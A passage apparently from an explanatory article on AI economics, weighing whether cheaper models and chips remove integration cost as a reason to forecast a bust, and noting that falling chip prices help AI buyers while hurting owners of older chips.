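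No comparable data series tracks integration cost. In June 2026 Covello said that some agents and models were "terrific", but that many companies were using them on data that was not ready for them. Lee said that old computer systems and established routines slow large companies down, and that the clearest gains are in companies built around AI from the start. Both points would also have applied to the hospitals that bought Watson. Cheaper and better models do not by themselves remove integration cost as a reason to forecast a bust.

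Falling prices also affect buyers and investors differently. When a new chip does the same work for less, companies that use AI pay less, which weakens Covello's objection. But companies that own older chips may have to rent them out for less, which would support Burry's argument and Cahn's expectation of losses. An analyst who doesn't say for whom AI is too expensive could therefore be right about investors but wrong about customers.
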